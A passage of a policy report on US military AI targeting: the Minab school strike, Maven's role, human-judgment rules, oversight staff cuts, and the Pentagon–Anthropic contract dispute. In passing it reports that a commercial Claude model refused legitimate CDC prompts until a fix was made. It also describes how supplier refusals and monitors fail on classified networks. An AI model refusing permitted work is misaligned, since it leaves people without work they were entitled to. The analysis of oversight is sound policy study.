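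One official told CNN that the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible missteps, and gave this as the reason for the delay in publishing. Central Command received the independent investigation's findings in April but then wanted to examine the matter further. Yet The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* cites CNN's finding in July that the Pentagon had put off the intelligence review. That review was the obvious next step if the error originated in years of intelligence records.

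Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, offered a partial defence to the House Armed Services Committee on 19 May, saying that the school was on an active IRGC cruise missile base, which made the case "more complex than the average strike" (Common Dreams, 2026). That would help explain the confusion over the label, but it would not make the school a lawful target, because a civilian building does not become a military objective by standing next to one. It also weakens any excuse based on ignorance, since a known base with civilians inside its walls calls for a closer look at each building.

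### What Maven did in the campaign

*AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that senior US officials have said openly that the Pentagon relied on the Maven Smart System to identify the campaign's most important targets and to help choose the weapons for them. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that, with Maven's help, US and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 in the first month. The monthly figure averages about 430 a day, close to the rate Israel reported for its first five weeks in Gaza.

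The military also reportedly used Maven with a model from the AI company Anthropic to plan strikes. NOTUS's *House Defense Committee Leaders Don't Know How AI Is Being Used* attributes this to a Wall Street Journal report and describes it as the first use of such a model in a major American war. Nobody has said publicly what the model contributed to the choice of any particular target.

The evidence about Maven's part in the Minab strike is thinner. Many people assumed the day after the attack that AI had picked the school, but on 18 March Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cited unnamed sources who said this was wrong. Bloomberg later cited sources who said that after the records had mislabelled the site, Maven included it among the places recommended for attack on the first day, and that some Central Command staff trusted Maven's recommendations too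 much. Bloomberg did not report that the software ordered or carried out the strike.

Both accounts trace the mistake to a record that people had failed to update. A program that recommended the site from such a record would have processed its data correctly and still produced a wrong target. O'Connor quotes former officials who said that the systems largely did what their designers had programmed them to do, and that the people behind them may have been unable to keep up. No published official investigation attributes the error to AI. If Bloomberg's sources are right about misplaced confidence, automation bias may have made people less likely to catch the error. The alerts that CNN describes would be the opposite failure, because people would have failed to act on a correct warning in the software.

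Maven may also have made the missing check harder. Bloomberg reported that the system greatly sped up preparing target lists, but staff still had to confirm what each building was. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment told O'Connor that militaries mainly use these systems to generate as many potential high-value targets as possible. A force could instead use the time saved to re-check old entries, and planners had an unusual opportunity to do so here because the United States and Israel chose the day the war began.

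In *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, Shabibi (2026) disputes the claim that Maven has made targeting more accurate or reduced harm, and finds no evidence for it. Those who make the claim should have to support it. But a rise in deaths does not prove that accuracy fell, because it may only reflect more strikes. To settle the question, the Pentagon would have to publish error rates for targets that staff developed with and without Maven.

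### What Congress asked and what the Pentagon answered

Jacobs, Ansari, Crow and more than a hundred other House Democrats sent their letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth on 12 March. It contained ten sets of questions. In the third, they asked what role AI had in selecting targets, assessing intelligence and making legal determinations, whether people reviewed its output, and at what point. In the same set, they asked whether the military had used AI, including Maven, to pick out the school and, if so, whether a person had checked that the target was correct. They also asked whether the department had used red teams and civilian environment teams, two of the remedies it had adopted after Kabul.

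The National reported that 46 Democratic senators had signed a similar letter the day before. Members of the U.S. Senate (2026) wrote to Hegseth that the reported use of AI "to select and prioritize targets" added to their concerns about civilian deaths.

The House members asked for a reply by 20 March. According to their follow-up letter of 8 October (members of the U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), the department told them that Central Command had opened an investigation under an officer from outside its own chain of command, and "will share the results of this investigation with Congress once it is completed". The department did not answer any of their questions, including the one about human verification. The October letter asked for the findings again and set a deadline of 26 October.

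At the May hearing, Adam Smith, the committee's senior Democrat, asked Cooper to acknowledge that the military had made a mistake. Cooper replied that the investigation was continuing and promised transparency afterwards. In July, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reported another public demand for the results. On 15 October, Bloomberg's sources said that senior officials planned to withhold the report until after the midterm elections of 3 November. As of 23 October, the Pentagon had not announced a release date.

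Smith complained that the military used to acknowledge such mistakes quickly, even while still investigating. The two Afghan cases largely support this. Central Command admitted the Kabul error after 19 days, and the military presented findings on Kunduz within eight weeks and on Kabul within ten. By 23 October, 237 days had passed since the strike on Minab.

Mike Rogers, the Republican chairman of the House Armed Services Committee, showed less interest in the details. When NOTUS asked him in early March about the use of AI in the war, he said that Congress did not have a detailed enough view to know whether a person always took part in approving strikes. He added that his plate was full and that he was "not looking for detail like that". Smith said that Congress needed much more information, and he intended to seek classified briefings.

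Rob Wittman, another Republican on the committee, told NOTUS that there was "never a situation where a human's not in the loop" when the military decided to use a weapon. He may well be right about Minab. David Petraeus, a retired general who once led Central Command, said in October that he also believed a person had made the final decision, but this was his own assessment, and the investigation had not been published. Neither statement answers the question in the House letter, because a person can approve a target without finding out whether the information about it is true. All that is known about Minab suggests that this happened there.

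### The check that failed in each case

| Strike | False belief | Evidence available before the strike | Check that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kunduz, 2015 | The building was a Taliban-held headquarters | Hospital's coordinates on the no-strike list at Bagram | Comparing the target with the list |
| Kabul, 2021 | The car carried explosives | Ambiguous video, including footage of a child | Challenging the team's interpretation |
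| Minab, 2026 | The building belonged to a military base | Satellite images and a school website; reportedly also alerts and a note | Re-verifying an old record |

More time would have helped in some of these cases but not others. The headquarters at Bagram had about a minute between the radio message and the first shot, so even a short mandatory pause might have let someone look up the coordinates. In Kabul the analysts had all day, and at Minab the building had stood in plain view for years and didn't require a decision within minutes.

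The remedy for one case would not necessarily have prevented another. Having crews carry the no-strike list makes a repeat of Kunduz less likely, but Ahmadi's Corolla could not have been on such a list, and a school that the database records as a barracks may not be on it either. A red team might have questioned the story about the Corolla, but it would have had no time to question the Kunduz strike. For Minab, the most direct safeguard is an expiry date that removes a building from the list of approved targets unless someone has confirmed its use within, for example, the past six months. Commanders would then lose some valid targets on the first day of a war, or would have to assign more analysts beforehand to keep the list current.

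The civilian-harm plan that followed the Kabul strike should have provided another chance to catch the error. Bloomberg reported that specialists in civilian harm did not assess the Minab site before the strike, and linked this to staff cuts and decisions about the team's role. These specialists would have looked for schools, while the targeting staff were looking for IRGC facilities.

Software could do part of this work. The Decoder reports that some targeting experts favour automatically comparing target lists with public services such as Google Maps and marking discrepancies for a person to examine. This might well have exposed the old label, because the school had a website and a visible playground. It would not have helped with a private car, and marking a discrepancy protects nobody unless the strike is blocked until someone resolves it. CNN's sources say the planners of the Minab strike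 were already shown alerts and could proceed anyway.

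## How policy can weaken human control without abolishing the rule

US officials can reduce human checking of targets without abolishing human approval. Directive 3000.09 requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" but sets no minimum. How much judgment a target gets depends on details such as who reviews it, for how long and with what evidence. The president, the defence secretary or a commander can change most of these details without a vote in Congress, within the limits of the law of war and a few statutes.

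Official assurances offer little protection. In June 2026 a Defense Department official told NOTUS, for *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that established policy ensured "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions", and cited the directive. But the directive does not require a human in the loop, so the department could drop this assurance without amending any rule.

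### Who can change each rule

| Layer | Who can change it | Does the public learn of a change? | What it can alter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty | Governments by agreement; one state can withdraw but cannot rewrite it alone | Yes | What armed forces may lawfully do |
| Statute | Congress, with the president's signature or by overriding a veto | Yes, apart from classified annexes | Binding duties, reports to Congress, offices and money |
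| Presidential memorandum | The president | Sometimes | Orders to departments, within existing law |
| Department directive | The defence secretary or deputy secretary | Usually, though some are restricted | Definitions, exemptions, testing and senior review |
| Rules of engagement | The president, the defence secretary and authorised commanders | Rarely in detail | Who may approve a strike, on what evidence and at what risk to civilians |
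| Unit procedure | The unit's commander | Almost never | Minutes per target, sources consulted and software settings |

Each layer has to comply with those above it, but the lower layers have the most effect on what a reviewer does, and outsiders learn the least about them. Suppose an air operations centre requires analysts to open the original intelligence on each building and allows ten minutes per building. One analyst can review 48 buildings in eight hours. If the commander instead lets analysts rely on a summary and allows two minutes, the same analyst can review 240, even though a person still approves every building and the directive has not changed.

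Congress has made some changes harder to hide. Section 251 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2024 requires the defence secretary to notify the congressional defence committees within 30 days of modifying Directive 3000.09, and a later provision requires notice of waivers. But the committees might not publish these notices, and neither provision covers rules of engagement or an operations centre's procedures.

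### Rewriting the directive

President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11) on 5 June 2026. It aims to adopt AI faster, adapt commercial and open-source technology, ensure that systems are reliable and controllable, and keep commanders and agency heads accountable. It also rescinds a Biden-era memorandum on AI in national security, along with its associated guidance.

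The White House gave the defence secretary 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09, and ordered a review every year after that. The update must ensure "the deliberate adoption of AI systems that respect the chain of command" and follow the memorandum's four aims. The memorandum does not specify which clauses to change, and it neither keeps nor removes the requirement for human judgment. Its only mention of human oversight is an accusation that America's competitors neglect it.

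The memorandum does require AI systems to be controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and "take corrective action as needed". A drone that attacks by itself while an operator watches could meet that definition, since the correction could come after a strike. The requirement is closer to having a person on the loop than in it.

A week after Trump signed the memorandum, Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator and Marine Corps combat veteran, sent Hegseth six questions and asked for answers by 26 June:

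- How would the update prevent friendly fire from autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, and from the recommendations of targeting software?
- Had the department assessed whether adversaries wanted to use incidents involving autonomous weapons to cost the United States its access to allied territory?
- How was it balancing rapid adoption against the risk that adversaries would manipulate these weapons into killing civilians or friendly troops?
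- What safeguards protected civilians in countries that host US forces?
- Had the department briefed allies about autonomous weapons in, or passing through, their territory?
- Which civilian-harm staff covered these weapons and targeting software, and did the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which buys and develops such weapons, have any of its own?

Two of these questions concern decision-support software, which the 2023 directive mostly does not cover. The questions about adversaries add a military reason for caution. An enemy could exploit a flaw in a hastily fielded weapon to make it kill civilians in an allied country, whose government might then restrict or expel US forces. Gallego had received no reply when NOTUS interviewed him the following week.

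There is no public sign that the department has issued the revised directive, so it is not possible to say what, if anything, has changed. In mid-August 2026 the Department of War's official list of directives, *DoW Issuances*, still gave 25 January 2023 as the date of Directive 3000.09 and recorded no later change. That was three weeks before the deadline, so it is not conclusive, but Wood and Hamilton were still describing the 2023 text in September. No announcement or press report of a new version seems to have appeared by 5 December, three months after the deadline.

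A new version of the directive might also exist without being public. The department cleared the 2023 directive for release and announced it, but its list of directives includes some that only people with a department certificate can open, including one on defence against small drones. One entry's subject is listed only as "Classified Title". NSPM-11 also calls for a classified annex.

A revision could keep the clause on human judgment and still weaken the process around it. At present, three senior officials must all approve an autonomous weapon before development and again before fielding. Suppose each official has an independent 30% chance of rejecting a flawed weapon. The chance that at least one rejects it is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. If the revision left the decision to one official, the chance would fall to 30%. The real difference would probably be smaller, since all three officials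 may read the same briefing.

Widening an exemption would have a less visible effect. The department must notify Congress when it waives the senior review for a weapon, but a weapon that the directive exempts does not need a waiver, so a commander might field the same drone under an exemption without triggering that notice.

Annual reviews could strengthen the rules or weaken them. The 2012 directive lasted ten years, which left gaps as technology changed. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (2026) therefore supports reviewing the directive on a fixed cycle. But a yearly review also gives officials an opportunity every year to relax a requirement. Small changes to testing or exemptions will probably attract less attention than one large rewrite.

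### Exempting or reclassifying a weapon

Officials can also change how they apply the directive to a particular weapon without changing its text. Just Security notes that some weapons can operate fully autonomously and are semi-autonomous only because of doctrine and policy. Anduril's Altius drone, whose operator reportedly approves each target, appears to be one. To let the drone choose targets, the army would need specific approval under the current directive, but it would not need new hardware, and outsiders might not notice the change.

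Commanders could also stretch the category of semi-autonomous weapons by describing targets more broadly. The directive allows an operator to select a specific group, such as a particular formation of tanks. If officials accepted "the armoured vehicles in this valley" as a group, a drone could choose among hundreds of vehicles without a senior review of its autonomy. According to Just Security, the wording suggests a narrower reading, but the department has not made clear how narrowly a group must be defined.

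Just Security therefore recommends a modest revision that would keep the three official categories, clarify what counts as a target group, and explain where newer systems belong. One example is what the company Scale AI calls "agentic warfare", in which AI agents plan, test and carry out several steps of an operation and propose courses of action to commanders. Just Security also argues that shared definitions help the public and Congress understand what the Pentagon is doing, since arms companies tend to describe their products in whatever terms win contracts.

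Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande of CSIS propose a larger change, which is to define an autonomous weapon as any agent, in a munition or in command software, that can select and engage targets without further human intervention. They argue that officials still look for autonomy in the drones themselves, while the software directing a group of drones may make the decision to strike.

Under that definition, a program that assigned targets to drones and launched them by itself would clearly need review, but one that proposed targets for an officer to approve might not, even if the officer accepted all of them within seconds. CSIS also writes that the directive would then cover any military agent "whose actions can lead to a kill", which is much broader and could include the Maven Smart System. The department would have to choose between the two wordings. Only the broader one would address cases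 like Minab, where a person apparently approved a target from an outdated record.

Just Security's proposals would be easier to adopt and would close a gap in the definition of a target group. They would do less about software that recommends targets. The department could cover that software in a separate rule on evidence and review times, without calling it a weapon.

Reclassification also affects testing. The Pentagon's "middle tier of acquisition" is a faster route for developing and fielding equipment. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, reported in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) that staff at the Pentagon's operational testing office worried that the armed services could use this route to avoid some operational and live-fire tests. GAO did not report a confirmed case of a service doing this.

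### Delegating approval downward

A policy change can move approval of a strike from a general to a colonel while still requiring that a person decide. US doctrine lets the joint force commander delegate authority over urgent targets several levels down. Israel's October 2023 order delegated authority to mid-ranking officers and raised the limit on civilian harm.

Delegation does not always weaken judgment, because an officer close to the fighting may know more about a village than a general in another country. People can also die while troops wait for a distant headquarters to decide. But junior officers may have less legal help and less freedom to refuse. A commander who delegates can keep some oversight by requiring junior officers to refer doubtful targets upward and by reviewing a sample of the targets they approve.

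The Pentagon's plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command raise a similar issue in the development and purchase of weapons. CSIS reports that in April 2026 Hegseth told Congress he would soon announce a "sub-unified" command, which would sit beneath an existing one. *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’* (Peniston, 2026) describes the command he announced on 30 September as the military's 12th combatant command, which would put it on the same level as US Central Command.

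*U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the command would have "service-like authorities" to speed up the adoption of autonomous and robotic systems across the armed forces. Hegseth said it would "fuse procurement with operations at scale" and let soldiers, engineers and entrepreneurs adapt equipment quickly. He also wanted to move decisions and money closer to frontline units. A temporary team called Project Agincourt is preparing for the command, led by Owen West, who is on leave as director of the Defense Innovation Unit, and Max Strasiser, a senior chief petty officer in the Navy SEALs.

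The department aims to have the Autonomous Warfare Command operating by 1 October 2027, but a new combatant command needs legislation. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a memo of 30 November in which West and Strasiser planned to issue guidance to the armed forces by 4 December, discuss the proposed powers with Congress by 31 December, and send Trump a nominee for commander by 7 January. They wrote that if Congress does not legislate, the secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary".

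These powers concern buying, organising and developing equipment. Neither the speech nor the memo, as Vincent reports them, changes who may approve a strike or who conducts the senior review under Directive 3000.09. The memo shows that the department believes it can carry out part of the plan without new legislation.

The command could affect human control indirectly, because an organisation created to field drones quickly would help decide what they can do and perhaps how crews learn to use them. If a revised directive let its commander approve autonomous weapons in place of the three senior officials, the same person would be responsible for fielding a weapon and for judging whether it was safe. The published plans do not propose this, but Congress could rule it out in the law that creates the command.

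### Raising the permitted risk

Officials can also keep every approval in place but change how much risk the approver may accept. The clearest example is the Israeli limit on civilian deaths. Raising it allowed officers to approve strikes they would previously have had to reject or refer upward. US forces could make a similar change through rules of engagement, and the public might learn of it only years later.

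The nearest recent American example concerns defence against drones, not civilian casualties in war. In *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military's counter-drone pursuits*, Vincent (2026) describes a memo of 28 September that told officials reviewing counter-drone requests to treat delays as operational risks. Vincent reports that the corrected copy, dated 5 November, instructs senior officials to record any delay or denial of a request to use counter-drone equipment as a "risk of inaction" and report it to the task force that coordinates counter-drone work.

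Recording delay is reasonable because delay carries a risk, but the reported instructions don't call for a similar record of the risks of approval. Suppose an office receives ten requests, and one of the devices would interfere with the navigation of medical helicopters. Taking time to examine all ten would produce ten reports of delay, while approving them immediately would produce none and leave the danger unnoticed until a helicopter crashed. An official worried about their record would therefore have a reason to approve.

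There is no evidence that the department has extended the counter-drone reporting rule to strikes on people or buildings, but the imbalance would matter more if a commander applied the same approach to those targets. An analyst's refusal to approve a house as a target without a second source would be recorded as a "risk of inaction", while approval of the wrong house would create no such record. Requiring an equally prominent record of the risks of approval would correct the imbalance without slowing every decision.

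### Cutting the staff who enforce the rule

Testing, legal review and civilian protection need staff. A secretary can keep the requirements but cut many of those staff, often under a general order to save money.

Congress created the office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983 to oversee realistic testing of weapons and report problems to lawmakers. On 27 May 2025 Hegseth ordered it to drop functions that were redundant or not required by statute. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reports GAO's finding that the office went from 126 civilian posts, 106 of them filled, to 30. After the order, 90 of the 173 weapons programmes on its oversight list came off.

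Some of those programmes had ended or merged with others, so removing them did not necessarily reduce scrutiny. In other cases, the office had decided that oversight was no longer needed. Even if nothing was added to the list, the remaining 83 programmes amount to about 2.8 per civilian post, compared with 1.6 per person before the cuts. This measure is rough, because the posts include administrative staff and exclude military personnel, but it suggests that dropping half the programmes did not make up for losing most of the staff.

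Staff who assess individual weapons told GAO that they had been assigned more programmes, programmes outside their expertise, or both. They said the cuts increased the risk that troops would receive weapons with "undocumented operational shortfalls". A stoppage on a support contract also disrupted their access to test data for about two months, and they had less secure office space for classified work. GAO concluded that the reductions limited how broadly and deeply the office could oversee testing, but it did not report that an autonomous weapon had failed as a result.

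Hegseth estimated that the reorganisation would save $300 million a year and argued that redundant and non-essential functions slowed the delivery of the best weapons to troops. GAO accepts that the changes streamlined some processes. Still, its findings show that a statute does little to protect an office if it establishes a duty but lets the department decide the number of staff. According to the Arms Control Association, a Senate committee wants to make the office responsible for ensuring that autonomous weapons work in realistic conditions, while the Pentagon's latest budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds.

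A smaller office is responsible for putting the department's AI principles into practice. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) summarises a GAO report published on 14 October. The Responsible AI Division had filled three of its ten authorised posts as of February 2026. By April, 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's plan for responsible AI were incomplete. A council meant to coordinate the work did not meet between late 2024 and August 2025.

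Officials told GAO that other work, including writing guidance on generative AI, had kept the division from organising meetings. The gap began before the Trump administration took office, so that administration's policies cannot be the only cause. The division's work also covers far more than weapons. But when policy relies on AI principles to govern targeting software that Directive 3000.09 does not cover, an understaffed office is less likely to turn those principles into tests, training and rules that a commander could use. GAO recommended that the department address the division's staffing and give the council a formal charter.

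Funding for autonomous weapons has moved in the opposite direction. CSIS reports that the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group started in late 2025 with a budget of $225 million, and that the request for fiscal year 2027 was about $54 billion, or 240 times as much. Congress may not approve that amount, but a department buying and testing drones on anything like that scale would need more people to check them, even if it streamlined every procedure.

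The most direct evidence on civilian protection is Bloomberg's report that cuts to specialist staff were partly to blame for the lack of a civilian-harm assessment at Minab. The plan that called for these specialists after the Kabul strike was approved only by a defence secretary, so a successor could give it less priority. Without the specialists, a strike could still pass every required approval, but the person approving it would be less likely to hear that the building was a school.

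### The case for faster procedures

The administration argues that slow procedures also endanger people. NSPM-11 says that AI can protect troops and enable precise operations that reduce civilian harm. It also says that earlier administrations imposed "undue bureaucracy" on AI adoption while competitors continued to deploy military AI and autonomous technology. The administration promises to move faster while "maintaining rigorous oversight".

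The case is strongest for defence against drones. Unauthorised drones have repeatedly flown over US military bases, some reportedly in coordinated swarms. Vincent reports that safety reviews, radio-frequency approvals and permission to run software on military networks have all slowed the response. The September memo asks for a single network-approval process that would take days or weeks instead of months for systems that have already passed testing. If several offices are doing the same work, removing the duplication speeds up fielding without reducing human judgment.

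That does not show that the senior review of autonomous weapons causes similar delays. Human Rights Watch (2023) notes that, as of 2019, no weapon was known to have gone through it. More recently, DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* said the department had disclosed little about how it applies the process. If the review has delayed needed weapons, the department could support its case by publishing how many weapons it has reviewed and how long each review took, without naming the weapons.

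CSIS makes a broader argument for speed, saying that "indefinite caution is not a neutral posture" because Russia is learning from each use of autonomous drones in Ukraine. It recommends that US forces start experimenting now, in training and exercises they control, and systematically evaluate how systems fail. This is a good argument for more experiments but a less persuasive one for weaker reviews before combat, since an exercise needs no live targets and the directive allows early research before senior approval. The paper is also inconsistent about how far behind the United States is, saying at one point that nobody has fielded true end-to-end autonomy on drones and later that Russia is fielding fully autonomous systems.

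Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the 2023 revision, was not especially worried about another one. He told NOTUS that the current version was written to adapt to new technology and that he trusted the military to want reliable weapons. Commanders have a strong interest in weapons that hit what they aim at, but a weaker interest in discovering that the target was wrong, particularly if the strike appears successful and nobody investigates. Horowitz also said that Congress could help by passing a law that sets out the human role in decisions to use force. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, warned that any policy might be out of date within six months. That is a reason to leave technical details out of a statute, but not a reason to leave out basic duties.

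### What no policy can waive

A president or defence secretary can remove a review that American policy requires, but cannot make an unlawful attack lawful. Customary law and the Geneva Conventions of 1949, which the United States has ratified, apply regardless of Directive 3000.09. The duties of distinction, proportionality and precaution remain in force, as does the ban on weapons that cannot distinguish civilians from military targets. The directive allows the senior review to be waived for an "urgent military need", but such a need is not an exception to these duties.

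NSPM-11 states that agencies must follow applicable law when carrying it out. The Pentagon's Law of War Program is a department directive, so the secretary could change its internal procedures, but not the international obligations behind them.

These obligations limit attacks but do not specify how much humans must be involved. No treaty in force expressly requires two sources for every target, half an hour of review, approval by a general or senior review of autonomous weapons. Governments can therefore remove all of these protections while still promising to comply with the law of war.

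The word "feasible" also leaves room to weaken checks by cutting staff. A headquarters with ten civilian-harm specialists can check more buildings than one with three. If officials cut seven of the ten, they might say that the missing checks were no longer feasible. That argument is weak when the government created the shortage and could choose to strike fewer targets, but the law does not specify how many specialists a force must employ.

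Criminal responsibility also depends heavily on what people knew. The US military found no war crime at Kunduz because those involved did not know the building was a hospital. On that reasoning, a policy that gave the people approving strikes less information could lead to more attacks on hospitals and schools without making anyone guilty of a war crime.

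## Limits that AI suppliers write into military contracts

A supplier's contract can set limits on a military's use of AI that officials cannot change on their own. In 2026 the US Defense Department tried to rule out such limits. The AI company Anthropic refused to let the department use its Claude models for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans, and the department excluded Anthropic from its supply chain.

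### What still works on a classified network

A supplier can put a restriction in the contract or in a usage policy, a list of things customers agree not to do. Developers can also train a model to refuse certain requests. If the supplier runs the model on its own computers, it can monitor what users ask and cut off a customer who breaks the terms.

Much of this stops working once a military installs the model on a network that the supplier cannot see. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling in one of Anthropic's two cases against the department, once Anthropic hands a finished Claude model to the department or a contractor, it cannot read users' prompts or access, alter or shut down the model. Claude Gov, the version for national security users, includes a monitor that scores prompts for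 risk, but Anthropic cannot see the scores and the monitor cannot block anything.

| Method | On a classified network the supplier cannot see |
|---|---|
| Contract term or usage policy | Still binding, but the supplier has to learn of a breach from someone else |
| Refusals trained into the model | Still work, because they are part of the model |
| Control of deployment | Ends at handover, although the supplier can withhold the next version |
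| Monitoring | Only the government or its contractor can see the results |

Training a model to refuse requests is a poor way to enforce limits on targeting. If a user asks a model to rank twenty vehicles by how closely they resemble a missile launcher, it may be unclear from the request whether an officer will study the ranking or a program will send drones at the first three. Refusals can also block legitimate work. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention until Anthropic and its partners worked on a fix.

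### How the dispute began

US defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Department of Defense announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). Anthropic's terms for defence work were looser than its commercial terms. They allowed offensive cyber operations, for example, but always "prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare".

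That autumn, during talks about putting Claude on the department's GenAI.mil platform, officials told Anthropic to drop every restriction and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them and kept those two. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to include "any lawful use" language in every contract for AI services.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the weapons restriction by saying that today's most advanced models were "simply not reliable enough" to power fully autonomous weapons, though he accepted that such weapons might prove critical to national defence. The department was not publicly known to be using any such model inside an autonomous weapon, so the dispute was over whether it would be allowed to do so in future.

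Two episodes made the department more suspicious. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, said that in a meeting on 4 December Anthropic's leaders expected the department to call the company in real time if it wanted an exception to a restriction. Later, an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor about the use of Claude in a military operation. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) cites media reports in the court record that identify the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. Amodei told the department that Anthropic had no objection to that use.

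Anthropic says that its exceptions covered "high-level usage areas, and not operational decision-making". That fairly describes a ban fixed in advance, but not the telephone call. If Michael's account is right, a commander would have had to wait mid-operation for a company's answer.

### The measures against Anthropic

On 24 February Hegseth gave Amodei until 5 p.m. on the 27th to accept terms allowing "all lawful uses" of Claude. If he refused, the department would designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei publicly refused on the 26th.

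The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Defense Department and others six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced the designation and said that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. The war with Iran began a day later, and the military reportedly still used an Anthropic model in it.

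Hegseth signed the formal determination on 3 March. The next day, Michael emailed Amodei about new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here." The department's chief information officer nevertheless told staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

The department relied on two laws. Section 3252 of Title 10 covers the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. Section 4713 of Title 41, part of a 2018 procurement law, covers the risk that "any person" will sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product to deny or disrupt its use. Challenges under the 2018 law go directly to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, so Anthropic filed two cases on 9 March.

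### Two courts, two results

| Date in 2026 | Court | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 26 March | District court, California | Suspends the section 3252 designation and the orders by Trump and Hegseth |
| 8 April | D.C. Circuit | Refuses to suspend the section 4713 designation while the case continues |
| 27 August | District court, California | Sets aside the section 3252 designation and grants a permanent injunction |
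| 25 September | D.C. Circuit | Upholds the section 4713 designation by two votes to one |

The March injunction and the April decision concerned different designations, and the government was still complying with the injunction in August. The Congressional Research Service incorrectly wrote that the April decision undid the injunction.

In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and had denied the company a fair chance to respond beforehand. She also found that Anthropic did not meet section 3252's definition of a risk. The government had first argued that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. When the evidence showed that Anthropic had no means of doing so, the government argued instead that it might tamper with the next version. The government conceded that Claude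 was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Under Lin's ruling, the department could still end its contracts with Anthropic and buy from another supplier.

In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit applied the broader law. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude, and that these had more than once stopped the model from performing tasks for government users. Under his reading of "manipulate", the company's good intentions did not matter. It also did not matter that Anthropic could not change a deployed model, because the department would need new versions and could not rely on systems "trapped in amber".

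The majority also rejected the free speech claim, in a passage reproduced in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026). It reasoned that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years without penalty, and that the department acted only after the company rejected a contract term. Lin had drawn the opposite conclusion from much the same events, partly because the restrictions had been in place for two years without the department calling them a security risk.

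Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. Because the law lists "manipulate" alongside sabotage and malicious tampering, she thought the word covered only deceptive and subversive acts, not a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". She warned that any company that replaced Anthropic would also have to choose between accepting the secretary's demands and risking a designation.

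Her warning matters most for trained refusals, the only technical limit that still works on a classified network. The majority treated them as a reason for exclusion, so a supplier that builds one into a military model now takes a legal risk, even if it tells the customer. The law requires the secretary to find in writing that exclusion is necessary and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available, but the majority accepted a "clean break" with Anthropic without requiring the department to examine each use of Claude.

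The model's unpredictability also supports both sides. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Judge Neomi Rao called the model "a fundamental black box" at the hearing in May. That is a reason for the department to distrust its supplier and an equally good reason to keep the model from choosing whom to kill.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the company's argument that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought a rehearing likely because the full court had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. The petition was still pending when he wrote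 on 20 November. The exclusion under the 2018 law remains in force until a court or the department changes it.

### What other suppliers accepted

OpenAI announced an agreement with the department as the department's talks with Anthropic collapsed. OpenAI and the department had reportedly agreed on a "safety layer", which Amodei dismissed as "safety theater" in a leaked message to his staff. His message is weak evidence about the agreement's terms because he runs a competitor, wrote it within hours of Trump's order and later apologised for it.

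The department's demands are better documented. It reportedly made the same demand of other AI companies, and TechInformed's *Pentagon labels Anthropic a supply chain risk after safeguards dispute* reports Anthropic's statement that the department would contract only with companies that accepted "any lawful use". Hegseth told Amodei that many other vendors had "never raised" such concerns. Google, OpenAI and xAI therefore probably faced the same clause in any new contract, though they may have negotiated extra wording. Their original contracts predate Hegseth's January order by six months.

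A safety layer might restrict use in practice, depending on who controls it. If the supplier can adjust the layer, the layer may block some requests that a contract for "all lawful uses" permits. The department could then demand that the supplier remove the block and, after the September ruling, could also threaten to exclude the company. If the department controls the layer, officials can change its settings just as they can their own procedures.

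### If the policy changes

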